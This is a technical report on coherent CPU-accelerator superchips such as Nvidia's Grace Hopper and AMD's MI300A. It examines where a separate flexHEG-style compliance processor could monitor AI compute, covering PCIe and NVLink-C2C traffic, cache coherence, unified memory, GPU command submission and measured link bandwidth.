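# Coherent CPU-accelerator superchips and where a separate monitoring processor could still be placed

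## What is a host link, and why would anyone put a monitor on it?

A host link connects a computer's CPU to an accelerator, a chip built for the parallel arithmetic used in AI. The CPU is the general-purpose processor that runs the operating system and ordinary programs, and it sends data and commands to the accelerator over this link. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), and the usual host link is PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its devices. The CPU is called the host because the accelerator does not start work on its own; a program on the CPU supplies the data and launches each job.

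Since 2024 a group of researchers has proposed fitting accelerators with a small monitoring processor that would sit between the chip and the outside world. It would check the chip's use against agreed rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model, and in some versions it could stop a job that broke them. The idea is easiest to understand in a server where the CPU and accelerator are separate parts joined by a link. Many recent AI machines instead use superchips, which leave fewer places to put a separate monitor. Nvidia's Grace Hopper and Grace Blackwell connect the two processors through a far faster link over which they share memory, and AMD's MI300A puts both in one package.

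### One job on a conventional server

In a conventional AI server, the CPU and the accelerator each have their own memory. The CPU's memory sits in modules on the motherboard. The accelerator uses high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked beside its die in the same package to keep the wires between them very short. On Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, HBM delivers about 3 terabytes a second. A PCIe link connects the CPU and the accelerator. The H100 uses sixteen lanes of fifth-generation PCIe, which carry about 64 gigabytes a second (GB/s) each way. Because the link is so much slower than HBM, a program normally copies its data into HBM before the accelerator starts processing it.

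Take a program that multiplies two square matrices of 16-bit numbers, each with 16,384 rows. Each matrix fills about 0.54 GB.

1. The program asks the driver, the software that controls the accelerator, to reserve space in HBM and copy the matrices there. The CPU does not move the bytes itself. The accelerator has circuits for direct memory access (DMA), by which a device reads or writes memory elsewhere in the machine without the CPU handling each byte, and these circuits pull both matrices across PCIe in about 17 milliseconds.
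2. The CPU queues a kernel, which is a program for the accelerator. The kernel's machine code crossed the same link earlier, when the application loaded it. The CPU now writes a launch command into a queue in memory, with the address of the code, the addresses of the matrices in HBM and the number of parallel threads to start.
3. The CPU signals the device by writing to a "doorbell", a register on the accelerator that the CPU can address as if it were memory. The accelerator fetches the command and runs the kernel. The arithmetic comes to about 8.8 trillion operations, some 9 milliseconds at the H100's peak rate, and the matrices stay in the accelerator's own memory throughout.
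4. The accelerator writes a completion mark into memory that the CPU checks, or interrupts the CPU. The program then queues a copy in the other direction, and the result crosses PCIe in another 8 milliseconds.

The copying takes longer than the multiplication, so programmers keep data in HBM as long as they can. In a training run, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may stay there for days. Meanwhile, the accelerators exchange intermediate results over NVLink, Nvidia's link between GPUs, and over the data-centre network. The host link then carries kernels, launch commands, new training data and an occasional saved copy of the weights. In many servers, network traffic also uses the accelerator's PCIe lanes, because the network interface controller (NIC), which connects the server to the network, can read HBM by DMA without first copying the data to the CPU's memory.

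For anyone who wants to know what an accelerator is doing, PCIe is therefore a thin stream with the instructions in it.

### The flexHEG proposal

The plan to put a processor at this boundary is called flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and is motivated by a lack of trust between states. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states are reluctant to regulate their own AI developers without credible assurance that their competitors will do the same. Current ways of giving that assurance would expose secrets, and there is hardly any third party that all the major powers would trust to inspect and report only the outcome. A chip that anyone could audit might do the inspecting and reporting instead.

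Software alone would be quicker to deploy, but *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, objects that zero-knowledge proofs, which cryptographically prove a statement without revealing the data behind it, still require an extreme amount of computation at the scale of AI. Monitoring with no basis in hardware is easy to tamper with.

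*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, a short memo from August 2024, sets two requirements. First, there should be no technically viable way to bypass the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, without leaving the device permanently inoperable. Second, the people who decide the rules should be able to change them without new hardware, so the checking processor must run general-purpose programs. The design has four layers: a secure processor that determines compliance, the inputs it uses to decide, tamper detection with a means of disabling the chip, and a power source that keeps these protections working when the device is unplugged.

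One input is an "accelerator interlock", which requires executable instructions to pass through the compliance processor before they load into the main chip. In the matrix job above, these would include the kernel's machine code and presumably the launch command. The memo's other inputs include performance counters, authenticated messages from compliance processors on other chips, and a clock that an owner cannot turn back.

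An interim report from the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024), extended the monitoring from instructions to all traffic. It placed the processor between the accelerator and everything outside it, with access to all data and instructions in both directions and ideally to snapshots of memory as well. It favoured a separate chip over a block of circuits inside the accelerator, because outsiders can audit a separate chip with clear access to the communication channels more easily than part of a closed-source design, and its makers can reuse it across accelerators. However, somebody in the supply chain could divert accelerators before the second chip is attached. Pairing the two cryptographically, so that the accelerator will not run without its particular partner, would remove this weakness but require changes to the accelerator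 itself.

The vocabulary settled a year later, in a series of reports for ARIA, a British government research funder. One of them, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), calls the checking chip a guarantee processor. This processor is meant to be small, simple and open-source, which is possible because it does not have to compete on speed with the accelerator. To double-check the work of one of the 192 processing units that Petrie and Aarne count on an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, it would still need roughly 1/192 of that GPU's computing power.

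Their interlock is any flexHEG component that sits on the main data path, so traffic has to pass through it. One use of this position is counting computation across a cluster. A single accelerator in a huge training run performs matrix multiplications that look like any other user's, and only the movement of data between accelerators shows that thousands of them are working on one model. In the scheme that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each interlock keeps a table with one row for every accelerator whose output could have influenced the local data. Each row records the number of operations that accelerator had performed. The interlock sends this table ahead of any outgoing data, and the receiving interlock merges it with its own table, keeping the higher figure in each row.

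The separate rows prevent double counting. Suppose accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and passes the result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. A single running total at A would count A's work twice and reach 5,000, while the table gives the correct 3,000. A million rows would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that accelerators already exchange. Data from outside the cluster are harder to handle, because a developer could pass off the output of an earlier run as training data. In the sketch, such data are either vouched for by auditors or held back long enough to make the trick impractical.

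According to Petrie and Aarne, another benefit of this position is that the interlock can treat the accelerator as a black box. If everything that enters and leaves the accelerator goes through the interlock, there is less need to understand or trust the circuits inside, the designer has to share fewer trade secrets, and adapting the monitor to a new type of accelerator takes less work.

This argument is stronger for the traffic than for the computation. A log of kernels records what the chip was told to run, which is evidence of what it did run only if we assume the accelerator follows its instructions. Without that assumption, the guarantee processor would have to recompute a random sample of results and compare them. To do that, it would need to read HBM by DMA, through several components that a sophisticated attacker could alter to return false data. Counting launches also doesn't measure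 how much the chip computed, because one kernel can contain a long loop and Nvidia's software can replay a whole recorded sequence of kernels on a single command.

The design also includes a secure enclosure, because otherwise the owner could bypass the interlock by soldering a wire around it. A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that someone has opened it, which suits agreements that include inspections. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects the breach and wipes the keys or destroys the chip. IBM and Private Machines sell small cryptographic processors with the highest US government rating for such protection. Nobody has publicly broken the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM one. Petrie and Aarne nevertheless think that state attackers can probably defeat the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate.

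An AI accelerator is also much harder to seal than a cryptographic card, because it gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat and sometimes breaks. Meta's Llama 3 training run, on 16,000 H100s, had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults accounted for 78% of the unexpected ones. A large enclosure around many accelerators would be quicker to design than one fitted to each chip, but somebody would soon need to open it for repairs.

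The goals have become more modest since the memo. Petrie and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the original vision, a device that enforces agreed rules fully automatically and never reports to anyone, was probably infeasible for early versions. They now treat enforcement as optional. A guarantee processor might only sign statements about how the chip has been used, which the chip's owner can show to others, and occasional physical inspections would back it up.

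Most of this exists only on paper. The 2024 interim report mentioned work on a proof of concept using off-the-shelf parts at under $5,000 a unit, which its builders did not expect to meet all the security requirements. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne describe measures an accelerator's power draw from outside. Related ideas are at a similar stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026), taxonomies of this kind find that the enforcement mechanisms in particular are still largely policy proposals rather than designs an engineer could build.

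### Why the slowest link is attractive

An interlock has to keep up with the traffic it checks, and the traffic gets heavier closer to the accelerator die. Petrie and Aarne compare three paths on the H100 and estimate how much of the chip's computing power it would take to encrypt each one, since an interlock may have to protect the data that leave the enclosure. They assume that the common AES-GCM method takes about 75 operations per byte and that an H100 performs 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second. Encryption would then use a share of the chip's computing power equal to the bandwidth times 75, divided by 1.98 × 10¹⁵.

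| Path on the H100 | Bandwidth | Share of computing power to encrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | about 3,000 GB/s | about 11% |
| NVLink | 900 GB/s | about 3% |
| PCIe | 128 GB/s | about 0.5% |

The NVLink and PCIe figures add both directions together, and the percentages are order-of-magnitude estimates. Dedicated circuits would be more efficient, and an interlock that only reads a buffer without encrypting anything would need even less. But the ratios don't depend on the method, because PCIe carries a seventh of NVLink's traffic and less than a twentieth of HBM's. Modern NICs already work in this range, encrypting up to 800 gigabits a second, or 100 GB/s, as the data pass through.

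For outside developers, Petrie and Aarne favour putting the monitor at the NIC. They also list positions on the accelerator die, on a small separate die beside it and in the HBM. They include PCIe in their comparison as the accelerator's route to the wider network, and do not recommend putting the monitor between CPU and accelerator. The case for the host link combines their bandwidth argument with the flexHEG memo's requirement that instructions pass through the checking processor. In a conventional server, PCIe is the slowest of the three paths and also carries the instructions to the accelerator.

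### Five conditions for inserting a monitor

Whether a separate device can go into a particular link depends on more than speed. The five conditions below are this report's own criteria. They draw on the flexHEG designs, but none of the proposals sets them out as a test.

- A gap: the two ends of the link are separate parts, with a slot, a cable or a stretch of circuit board between them where another device fits.
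- No way round: the traffic that matters has no other route into or out of the accelerator.
- A usable protocol: the device can answer each end as that end expects, either because the specification is open to its makers or because the vendor helps them.
- Readable data: the traffic is unencrypted or the device holds the keys, and its makers know the format well enough to interpret it.
- A sustainable speed: the device can handle the full bandwidth and adds little delay.

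PCIe in a conventional server does well on three of these conditions. There is a physical connection to interrupt, the protocol is an industry standard for which many firms already sell switches and signal repeaters, and the speed is within reach of existing network hardware. PCIe only partly meets the condition that traffic have no way around the monitor. An interlock at the accelerator's PCIe port would catch the kernels, the input data and any network traffic that uses the same lanes, but traffic between accelerators over NVLink would bypass it, and the counting scheme above depends on that traffic.

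A monitor may also be unable to read the traffic it intercepts. Nvidia's proprietary driver turns kernels into machine instructions before they reach the accelerator, so the monitor's makers would need Nvidia's help or extensive reverse engineering to interpret them. The H100 can also encrypt its PCIe traffic as part of confidential computing, a set of hardware protections that keep data secret while in use and produce signed evidence of what is running. With that feature on, a device on the link would receive only ciphertext unless it took part in the key exchange. Nvidia's current implementation also blocks other devices from reading HBM by DMA.

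## What changes when a CPU and an accelerator share coherent memory?

In the matrix job on a conventional server, the accelerator first copied both matrices into HBM, and a device on the PCIe link could have detected when that transfer began and ended. Coherent memory makes the copy optional. The GPU can read the CPU's memory directly, the CPU can read much of HBM the same way, and hardware keeps both from using outdated values. Data still travels between the chips, but it can move in 128-byte pieces whenever a running program accesses them, without a copy command.

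### One cache line, step by step

Processors keep recently used data in caches, which are small, fast memories close to the arithmetic circuits. They fill these caches in fixed-size blocks called cache lines. On Grace Hopper, which joins one Nvidia CPU to one Nvidia GPU, a line is 64 bytes on the CPU side and 128 bytes on the GPU side, according to *Harnessing Integrated CPU-GPU System Memory for HPC* (Schieffer, Wahlgren and colleagues, 2024). Each of the CPU's 72 cores has its own caches, and all the cores share a larger one. The GPU has a first-level (L1) cache in each of its 132 processing units and a second-level (L2) cache of about 50 MB shared across the chip. A variable can therefore be in main memory and several caches at once, and a write to one copy makes the others stale.

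Cache coherence is the set of hardware rules that prevents cores from using stale copies of data. In most CPU designs, either one core may write a cache line or any number of cores may read it at any moment. To enforce this rule, the hardware needs a directory, which records which caches hold the line.

Suppose that a program keeps a variable X in the CPU's memory and that both processors use it.

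1. A CPU core writes 5 to X. It first obtains the sole right to write that line, then changes the copy in its own cache. Main memory may still contain the old value.
2. A GPU thread reads X. Neither of its caches has the line, so the GPU requests it over NVLink-C2C, Nvidia's coherent link between the chips. The directory shows that a CPU cache has the newest version, and the reply carries 5. The GPU keeps the line in its caches, and the directory now lists it as a holder.
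3. The thread reads X again. The line is already in the GPU's cache, so nothing crosses the link.
4. The CPU core writes 6. The directory lists the GPU as a holder, so an invalidation message crosses the link and the GPU's L2 cache drops its copy.
5. The thread reads X a third time, finds no valid copy in L2 and fetches the line again, now with the value 6.

On a PCIe machine, software usually does the work of steps 4 and 5. If the CPU changes an array that the GPU has already received, the program has to copy the array again. If the programmer forgets to do so, the GPU computes with the old numbers.

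### Three meanings of "unified memory"

Nvidia and its programmers use "unified memory" loosely, and only some of what the term covers works like the five steps above. *Understanding NVIDIA Grace–Blackwell Unified Memory Through Placement-Controlled Microbenchmarks* (Graddon, Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2026) distinguishes three layers.

The most basic feature is a shared address space. Every location in the CPU's memory and in every GPU's memory has a unique address, so a program can tell from a pointer where the data is stored. Nvidia's *Unified and System Memory*, a chapter of its programming guide, lists this feature for all current GPUs, including those on PCIe. A shared address space doesn't move data or guarantee that one processor can read the other's memory.

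Managed memory adds software that moves data on demand. The operating system handles memory in pages, which on Grace Hopper are 4 or 64 kilobytes for the CPU and 2 megabytes in the GPU's own tables. A GPU thread that accesses a managed page outside HBM causes a page fault. The driver then moves the page, updates the tables that record its location and lets the thread continue. Even a program that never explicitly copies data can cause bulk transfers this way, because accessing four bytes may move the whole page.

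With hardware coherence, a processor can fetch a single cache line without moving the page. Nvidia's *Unified Memory* uses the term "hardware coherent" only for systems with a combined page table, which translates a program's addresses into physical ones. On Grace Hopper, this table sits in the CPU's memory, and a unit in the CPU translates addresses for both processors.

The three layers coexist in one machine, and software can still move pages on a coherent system. By default, hardware counters on Grace Hopper track how often the GPU reads each range of CPU memory. When a counter passes 256, the GPU interrupts the CPU, and the driver determines whether to migrate the pages to HBM. Schieffer and colleagues stress that migration serves only to improve speed, since the GPU could have kept reading the data from CPU memory.

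Even on a coherent system, the CPU cannot directly read GPU memory that a program reserves with cudaMalloc, the traditional command. The GPU keeps the address translations for that memory in a private page table. The physical link is probably not the obstacle, since the Linux patch *vfio/nvgrace-gpu* by Agrawal (2024), an Nvidia engineer, describes the GPU's memory as part of the CPU's physical address map, where software can use it like ordinary RAM. PyTorch, the most widely used AI framework, reserves GPU memory with cudaMalloc by default, so a lot of AI work on superchips still starts with an explicit copy.

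Programmers also have good reason to keep making copies. On GB200, the superchip in Nvidia's Grace Blackwell line, Graddon and colleagues ran a simple arithmetic kernel on a gigabyte of data. The kernel reached 3,963 GB/s when the data was in HBM and 304 GB/s when the GPU read it from CPU memory. In a second test, with 256 MB of managed memory, the GPU reached only 14.1 GB/s on data that the CPU had just written, because page faults and migration took up most of the time. Moving the same pages to HBM beforehand raised the speed to 4,606 GB/s. Moving pages beforehand helps less when the data doesn't fit in HBM, and the speed fell to 968 GB/s when the data was 125% of the GPU's memory capacity.

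### How Grace Hopper keeps its copies in step

Nvidia says that Grace Hopper is hardware coherent but has published little about how the coherence works. In *Consistency and Coherence of the NVIDIA Grace-Hopper Superchip* (2026), Bagchi, Srivastava and colleagues worked out much of the mechanism by running ordinary programs and timing them.

The first test was whether the two processors can safely pass messages through memory. One processor writes some data and then sets a flag, and the other waits for the flag and then reads the data. Because processors reorder memory operations to save time, the second processor could read the new flag but the old data. To prevent this, the first processor marks its write to the flag as a "release" and the second marks its read of the flag as an "acquire", which keeps the operations in order. GPU instructions also have a scope, which sets whether the ordering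 applies to one group of threads, the whole GPU or the entire system including the CPU.

Bagchi and colleagues generated 1,960 variants of this test, with messages going in both directions, and ran each one millions of times while other threads kept the memory busy. Old data appeared only when a mark was missing or a scope was too narrow, and the rules allow it in those cases. Such tests cannot prove that no violations exist, and the study covered only memory reserved with malloc, the standard C function. The results are still good evidence that a CPU program and a GPU program from different compilers can coordinate through shared memory alone.

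They devised "value-propagation tests" to find out how the hardware does this. Both processors, or two cores of one processor, start with a copy of X in their caches. The writer changes X and then a second variable, Y. The reader waits until it sees the new Y and immediately reads X, without an acquire. It gets the new value of X if the write had already invalidated its copy, and the old value if the copy survived. Reordering could also affect the result, but it occurred in only about 0.2% of runs in the earlier tests, so it can't explain an outcome that appears in nearly every run. Read times also showed which cache had supplied the value, since a read takes about 6 nanoseconds from the GPU's L1 and about 145 from its L2.

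The CPU's cores invalidate one another's copies, as in the textbook sequence, but a write inside the GPU does not invalidate copies in other L1 caches. After a write to X, a thread in another processing unit kept reading the old value from its own L1 cache. When that cache had no copy, the thread got the new value from L2, so the write must have gone straight through to L2. An acquire of sufficient scope made the reader discard its L1 copies. This design avoids sending invalidations to 132 separate caches, but it relies on programs to request fresh data when they need it.

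The coherent link keeps the CPU's caches and the GPU's L2 in agreement, but its protocol doesn't cover the GPU's L1 caches. A CPU write invalidated the copy in the GPU's L2 but not those in its L1 caches, so in step 5 above, the thread could still read 5 from its L1 cache if it skipped the acquire. A GPU write of any scope invalidated the CPU's copies.

Both the directory and the protocol are inferred. Bagchi and colleagues think the link uses something close to CHI, a coherence protocol published by the chip designer Arm. An atomic operation reads and changes a value in one indivisible step, and CHI allows a processor to carry one out at the memory holding the value, without fetching the cache line. When the CPU and GPU took turns changing a variable, each round took about 800 nanoseconds with atomic operations and about three times as long with ordinary reads and writes. These timings fit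 CHI well, though a private variant with the same behaviour would also produce them.

### What a device on the link would see

A monitor on PCIe can recognise a traditional copy as one event with a size and a destination. When an accelerator kernel reads the CPU's memory directly, thousands of threads request the same data as individual cache lines, in an order that depends on scheduling and on what the caches already hold.

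The addresses are also harder to interpret. The GPU translates each address before requesting the line, so the request contains a physical address, and neighbouring pages of one array may be far apart in physical memory. The observer would need the page table to reconstruct the array's layout, and the operating system can change that table while the program runs. Translation requests also cross the link, but only when the translation isn't already in the GPU's own small cache.

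Caches also reduce traffic on the link between the CPU and GPU. A GPU that reads the same cache line a hundred times may fetch it only once, and a CPU core with exclusive permission to write a line can change it repeatedly without sending anything over the link. Link traffic is therefore a poor measure of how often a program uses its data, especially for small items such as flags and queue positions. Large arrays don't fit in the caches, so a GPU program that repeatedly reads through tens of gigabytes of CPU memory will transfer nearly all of it over the link each time.

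Even with coherent memory, any data the GPU reads from CPU memory must cross the link between them at least once. But a monitor loses the copy command, which would have identified where a transfer begins and which data belong together.

For many programs, direct reads are also fast enough to replace the copy. Schieffer, Shi and colleagues (2026) measured both methods on Grace Hopper in *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading*. The GPU's copy circuits moved data from CPU memory to HBM at 333 GiB/s (about 358 GB/s). A kernel that read CPU memory directly reached up to 348 GiB/s, though in that test the GPU was divided into partitions. In the smallest partition, the copy circuits reached only 44 GiB/s, while direct reads reached 207 GiB/s. However, direct access uses the GPU's processing units to move the data, so the transfer cannot overlap with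 computation as it can when separate circuits do the copying.

### How commands reach the GPU

The flexHEG memo would send executable instructions through the compliance processor, so it matters how those instructions and the commands to run them travel on a coherent machine. Even on PCIe, most of the launch sequence in the matrix job went through ordinary memory. A hardware manual from Nvidia for its Volta generation, several generations before Hopper, lists four steps for submitting work:

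1. Write the commands into a stretch of memory, the pushbuffer.
2. Add an entry to a queue, giving the address of those commands.
3. Advance an index, also in memory, that marks how far the queue is filled.
4. Write the number of the channel, the context in which the work will run, to the doorbell register.

The first three steps write to memory, and only the last writes to a register. *Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (Yan, Karlin and Grant, 2026) reports the same arrangement in Nvidia's more recent open-source kernel driver. AMD's method is similar. An application writes packets into a queue, advances a pointer and writes to a doorbell, according to *User Mode Queues* in the Linux kernel documentation.

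Agrawal's patch shows that Grace Hopper keeps parts of PCIe. The Hopper GPU still appears to the operating system as a "PCI-like device" and still has the address windows through which a CPU reaches a PCIe device's registers and memory. One of them, BAR1, exists in hardware, but the CPU doesn't use it to reach GPU memory once the coherent link has started at boot. BAR0 also remains, and Yan and colleagues locate the doorbell there on Nvidia's GPUs. The driver now covers newer machines too. Williamson (2026) replied in May to a proposal on the kernel mailing list that lists GH200 (Grace Hopper), GB200 and GB300 among the existing entries.

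Commands and queue entries therefore probably travel as cache lines like any other data, and a small register write signals the GPU to read them. This description combines two sources: Yan and colleagues describe a doorbell reached through PCIe, and Agrawal deals mainly with memory. It is unclear from either source which wires carry the register write inside the superchip.

A monitor that caught the doorbell would learn little, because the value written is only a channel number. To recover the commands, Yan and colleagues modified the kernel driver so that it paused the program at every doorbell write. They used the channel number to find the driver's records, which gave the location of the queue and its current index. From those they calculated the address of the newest entry, translated it through the GPU's page tables, read the entry and repeated the translation to reach the commands.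 A device on the link has none of these records. It would have to get them from the driver, the GPU or a trusted component in the CPU, or reconstruct them from traffic that looks the same whether a line contains code, commands or training data.

Some work does not need a new doorbell signal. A program can launch a kernel once and leave its threads running while they check a flag in memory for the next task. *GICC (2026)*, which describes a communication system for supercomputers, calls such persistent kernels a common way to avoid the overhead of repeated launches. The CPU writes the new input and sets the flag, and the GPU starts work. Bagchi and colleagues tested this message-passing pattern, and their results imply that the waiting threads can keep checking a copy of the flag in the GPU's L2 until the CPU's write invalidates it, so the link might carry no traffic between tasks. A new job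 would then appear on the link as an invalidation followed by a few line requests.

Mesa's *Hardware docs*, written for an open-source graphics driver, describe GPU semaphores that hold queued commands until a value in memory meets a condition. A program could queue a job in advance and release it later with an ordinary memory write.

Both methods also work over PCIe. While a persistent kernel's threads wait for a flag, they occupy processing units that could be computing. Coherence reduces the overhead of the signal and makes it harder to distinguish from other memory traffic, but the kernel's machine code must still be loaded first. A monitor that could identify the code would therefore still have one chance to inspect it, though for a persistent kernel that might be days before the work being monitored for.

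### Moving 70 GB of model weights

A language model with 70 billion weights, stored at one byte each, fills 70 GB. Suppose the weights are already in the CPU's memory and the GPU now needs them.

| Arrangement | What passes between CPU memory and GPU | Time at the rated speed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy over PCIe at 64 GB/s | One transfer of 70 GB | 1.1 seconds |
| Copy over a coherent link at 450 GB/s | One transfer of 70 GB | 0.16 seconds |
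| Direct reads over the coherent link | About 547 million lines of 128 bytes | At least 0.16 seconds for each full pass |
| One shared physical memory | No copy; the GPU reads the weights in place | No transfer time |

Nvidia rates NVLink-C2C at 900 GB/s for both directions together, or 450 GB/s each way. Schieffer and colleagues measured 358 GB/s for copies in 2026, and at that speed the transfer would take about 0.2 seconds. The first two arrangements differ only in speed. A monitor that kept up with the faster link and could interpret its protocol would still detect one large block of data moving from one memory to the other.

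If the program leaves the weights in CPU memory, there is no single transfer to find. To generate text for one user, the GPU reads nearly all the model's weights for each token (a word or part of a word). Its L2 cache holds less than a thousandth of those 547 million lines, so it would request most of them again for every token. Reading the weights at 450 GB/s would limit generation to about six tokens a second. The limit would be about 50 if the GPU read them from HBM at the 3.4 TB/s that Schieffer and colleagues measured in 2024. An operator would normally move the 70 GB of weights into Grace Hopper's 96 GB of HBM, and would leave them in CPU memory only if something else needed the space.

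The driver may also move the weights to HBM without a copy command from the program. If the weights are in memory allocated with malloc and automatic migration is on, the GPU's repeated reads will push the access counters past their threshold. The driver can then move the weights in 64-kilobyte pieces, about a million in all, in an order that depends on which pages the GPU has used most. Once they are all in HBM, the weights stop crossing the link.

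AMD's MI300A makes even this movement unnecessary because its CPU and GPU share a single physical memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Programming and Optimizing Cache Coherent Heterogeneous Systems* (Wang, Mahar and colleagues, 2024) shows that Grace Hopper presents two memory regions to the operating system, one for each processor, while an MI300A presents one 128 GB region that both use. The weights go from disk or network into that memory, and the CPU passes the GPU an eight-byte address. A device outside the package could observe the 70 GB of weights only while they are being loaded.

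## How does Grace Hopper join its two chips, and what connections are left outside?

Grace Hopper, which Nvidia sells as the GH200, is a module with one Grace CPU and one Hopper GPU. According to Nvidia's architecture paper, the CPU has 72 Arm cores and up to 480 GB of LPDDR5X, a low-power memory that delivers up to 500 GB/s. The GPU has either 96 GB of HBM at 4 TB/s or 144 GB at 4.9 TB/s. NVLink-C2C joins the two chips at 900 GB/s in total (450 GB/s each way), about seven times the speed of sixteen PCIe lanes.

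The link is therefore nearly as fast as the CPU's own memory, and programs can treat that memory as a slower extension of HBM.

### One page table for two processors

On a PCIe machine, the CPU and the GPU keep separate page tables for the same program. If the program allocates memory with malloc, the GPU's table has no entry for it, and a GPU thread that uses the address will normally fail. The program can register the memory with Nvidia's driver first, but this is slow and locks the pages in place.

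GH200 uses Address Translation Services (ATS), a mechanism from the PCIe standard that lets a device request translations from the CPU. The GPU can then use nearly everything the CPU program can, including its global variables and any files it has mapped into memory. Schieffer and colleagues described in 2024 what happens when a GPU thread is the first to use a page that malloc has reserved:

1. The GPU looks for the address in its translation cache and finds nothing.
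2. A translation unit in the GPU sends a request over NVLink-C2C to the CPU's memory management unit, which searches the shared page table.
3. The table has no physical location for the page, because malloc reserves addresses without assigning memory to them. The CPU raises a page fault.
4. The operating system assigns the page to HBM, since a GPU thread touched it first, and updates the table.
5. The GPU receives the physical address, stores it in its translation cache and carries out the read or write.

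If a CPU thread had touched the page first, the operating system would have put it in LPDDR5X, and the GPU's request for data would also cross the link. The operating system treats the two memories as regions at different distances from each processor.

The operating system writes this table, so a monitor that used it to interpret the traffic would rely on software that the machine's owner controls.

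### How fast the link is in practice

Evans, in the 2022 conference talk *NVIDIA Grace*, gave Nvidia's first figures for the link, 429 GB/s for GPU reads of CPU memory and 407 GB/s for writes, before the company had finished chips. Outside researchers have since measured real machines. Khalilov, Fusco and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Data Movement in Tightly Coupled Heterogeneous Systems*, tested Alps, a Swiss supercomputer with four superchips per node. Xu, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Pie*, and Saxena, Ju and colleagues (2026), in *BOOST*, measured the link while building software to run language models.

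| Source | Method | CPU memory to GPU | GPU to CPU memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Rated maximum | 450 GB/s | 450 GB/s |
| Evans, 2022 | Pre-silicon, GPU reads and writes | 429 GB/s | 407 GB/s |
| Schieffer and colleagues, 2024 | Transfer benchmark | 375 GB/s | 297 GB/s |
| Khalilov and colleagues, 2024 | Copies by a GPU program | 420 GB/s | 374 GB/s |
| Xu and colleagues, 2024 | The nvbandwidth test tool | 419 GB/s | 371 GB/s |
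| Saxena and colleagues, 2026 | Peak rate of the link | 376 GB/s | Not given |

Measured bandwidth towards the GPU falls into two groups, near 420 and near 375 GB/s. The amount of CPU memory may explain the gap. Nvidia's March 2025 datasheet lists a maximum of 384 GB/s for the 480 GB version of LPDDR5X and 512 GB/s for the 120 and 240 GB versions. Schieffer's and Saxena's machines had 480 GB, and the Alps machine had 120 GB available per superchip. This explanation is uncertain, though, because Schieffer and colleagues also measured 486 GB/s from the CPU's memory, well above the datasheet's limit for that size.

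The CPU uses the link much less efficiently than the GPU. In the tests by Khalilov and colleagues, the GPU read CPU memory at 93% of the theoretical limit, but the CPU read HBM at only 53%. CPU writes to HBM reached 64% on an idle machine and fell to 17% while the GPU was reading CPU memory. *Performant Automatic BLAS Offloading on Unified Memory Architecture* (2025) found a similar imbalance with a standard memory benchmark: the CPU reached about 439 GB/s on its own memory and 146 GB/s on HBM.

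Small copies are slow in either direction. Xu and colleagues needed transfers above 16 MB to reach 95% of the available bandwidth. Lian, Ruwase and colleagues (2025) found in *SuperOffload* that the rate could fall to about 50 GB/s for small blocks and levelled off once blocks reached around 64 MB. An interlock would still have to handle the full rate, because AI software groups its data into large blocks to avoid this slowdown.

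Khalilov and colleagues measured latency with a chain of pointers, in which each read supplies the address of the next, so the processor can't overlap the reads. A CPU read of HBM took as long as a GPU read of CPU memory. They also timed a CPU thread and a GPU thread taking turns changing a flag. On a single superchip, the exchange was faster with the flag in HBM than in CPU memory.

One latency result from Khalilov and colleagues conflicts with the earlier account of caching. When the GPU repeatedly read a block of CPU memory too large for its L1 cache, the timings suggested that its L2 cache was not keeping the data. Bagchi and colleagues later found copies of CPU data in the L2 cache, and their result is probably more reliable because Khalilov and colleagues used an early-access machine. If the L2 cache does not keep data from some kinds of CPU memory, repeated reads of the same few megabytes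 would cross the link every time, and a monitor would detect more of the GPU's activity than the caching account implies.

### What AI software sends over the link

When a model and its working data fit in HBM, ordinary software sends little of either over NVLink-C2C. Saxena and colleagues say that current serving systems, which answer users' requests, leave the CPU's memory idle in that case. Traffic over the link grows when the data doesn't fit, which happens with fairly small models during training.

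Training commonly takes 16 bytes of memory per weight. Two hold the weight, two hold its gradient, which indicates how the weight should change, and twelve hold the optimizer state. The optimizer is the procedure that updates the weights using their gradients and a record of earlier steps. At this rate, six billion weights fill a 96 GB GPU before the program stores any intermediate results.

*SuperOffload* moves most of the optimizer state to the CPU's memory. In each training step, the GPU processes a batch of text and calculates gradients, starting with the model's last layer. It collects the gradients in 64 MB buckets and sends each full bucket to the CPU while it fills the next. The CPU updates the corresponding weights and sends them back. The last few buckets stay on the GPU, because the next step would otherwise have to wait for the CPU to return the updated weights.

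Earlier offloading software made the CPU wait for all the gradients so that it could check them for errors and limit their overall magnitude. On GH200 this left the GPU idle for 40–50% of each step. Lian and colleagues let the CPU start the update at once and run the checks afterwards, undoing the update in the rare cases where a check fails. They also moved the conversion of gradients from 16 to 32 bits onto the GPU. Software for PCIe machines sends 16-bit gradients to save bandwidth and converts them on the CPU, but on GH200 it was about twice as fast to convert them on the GPU and send them as 32-bit numbers.

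At four bytes per number, a model with ten billion weights would send up to 40 GB of gradients to the CPU in every step and receive up to 40 GB of weights in return, or about 600 buckets each way. In a conventional server, weights and gradients mostly stay in HBM, so the host link carries nothing nearly as distinctive. A monitor that could read the link between the two chips might recognise a training run from the volume alone and estimate the model's size.

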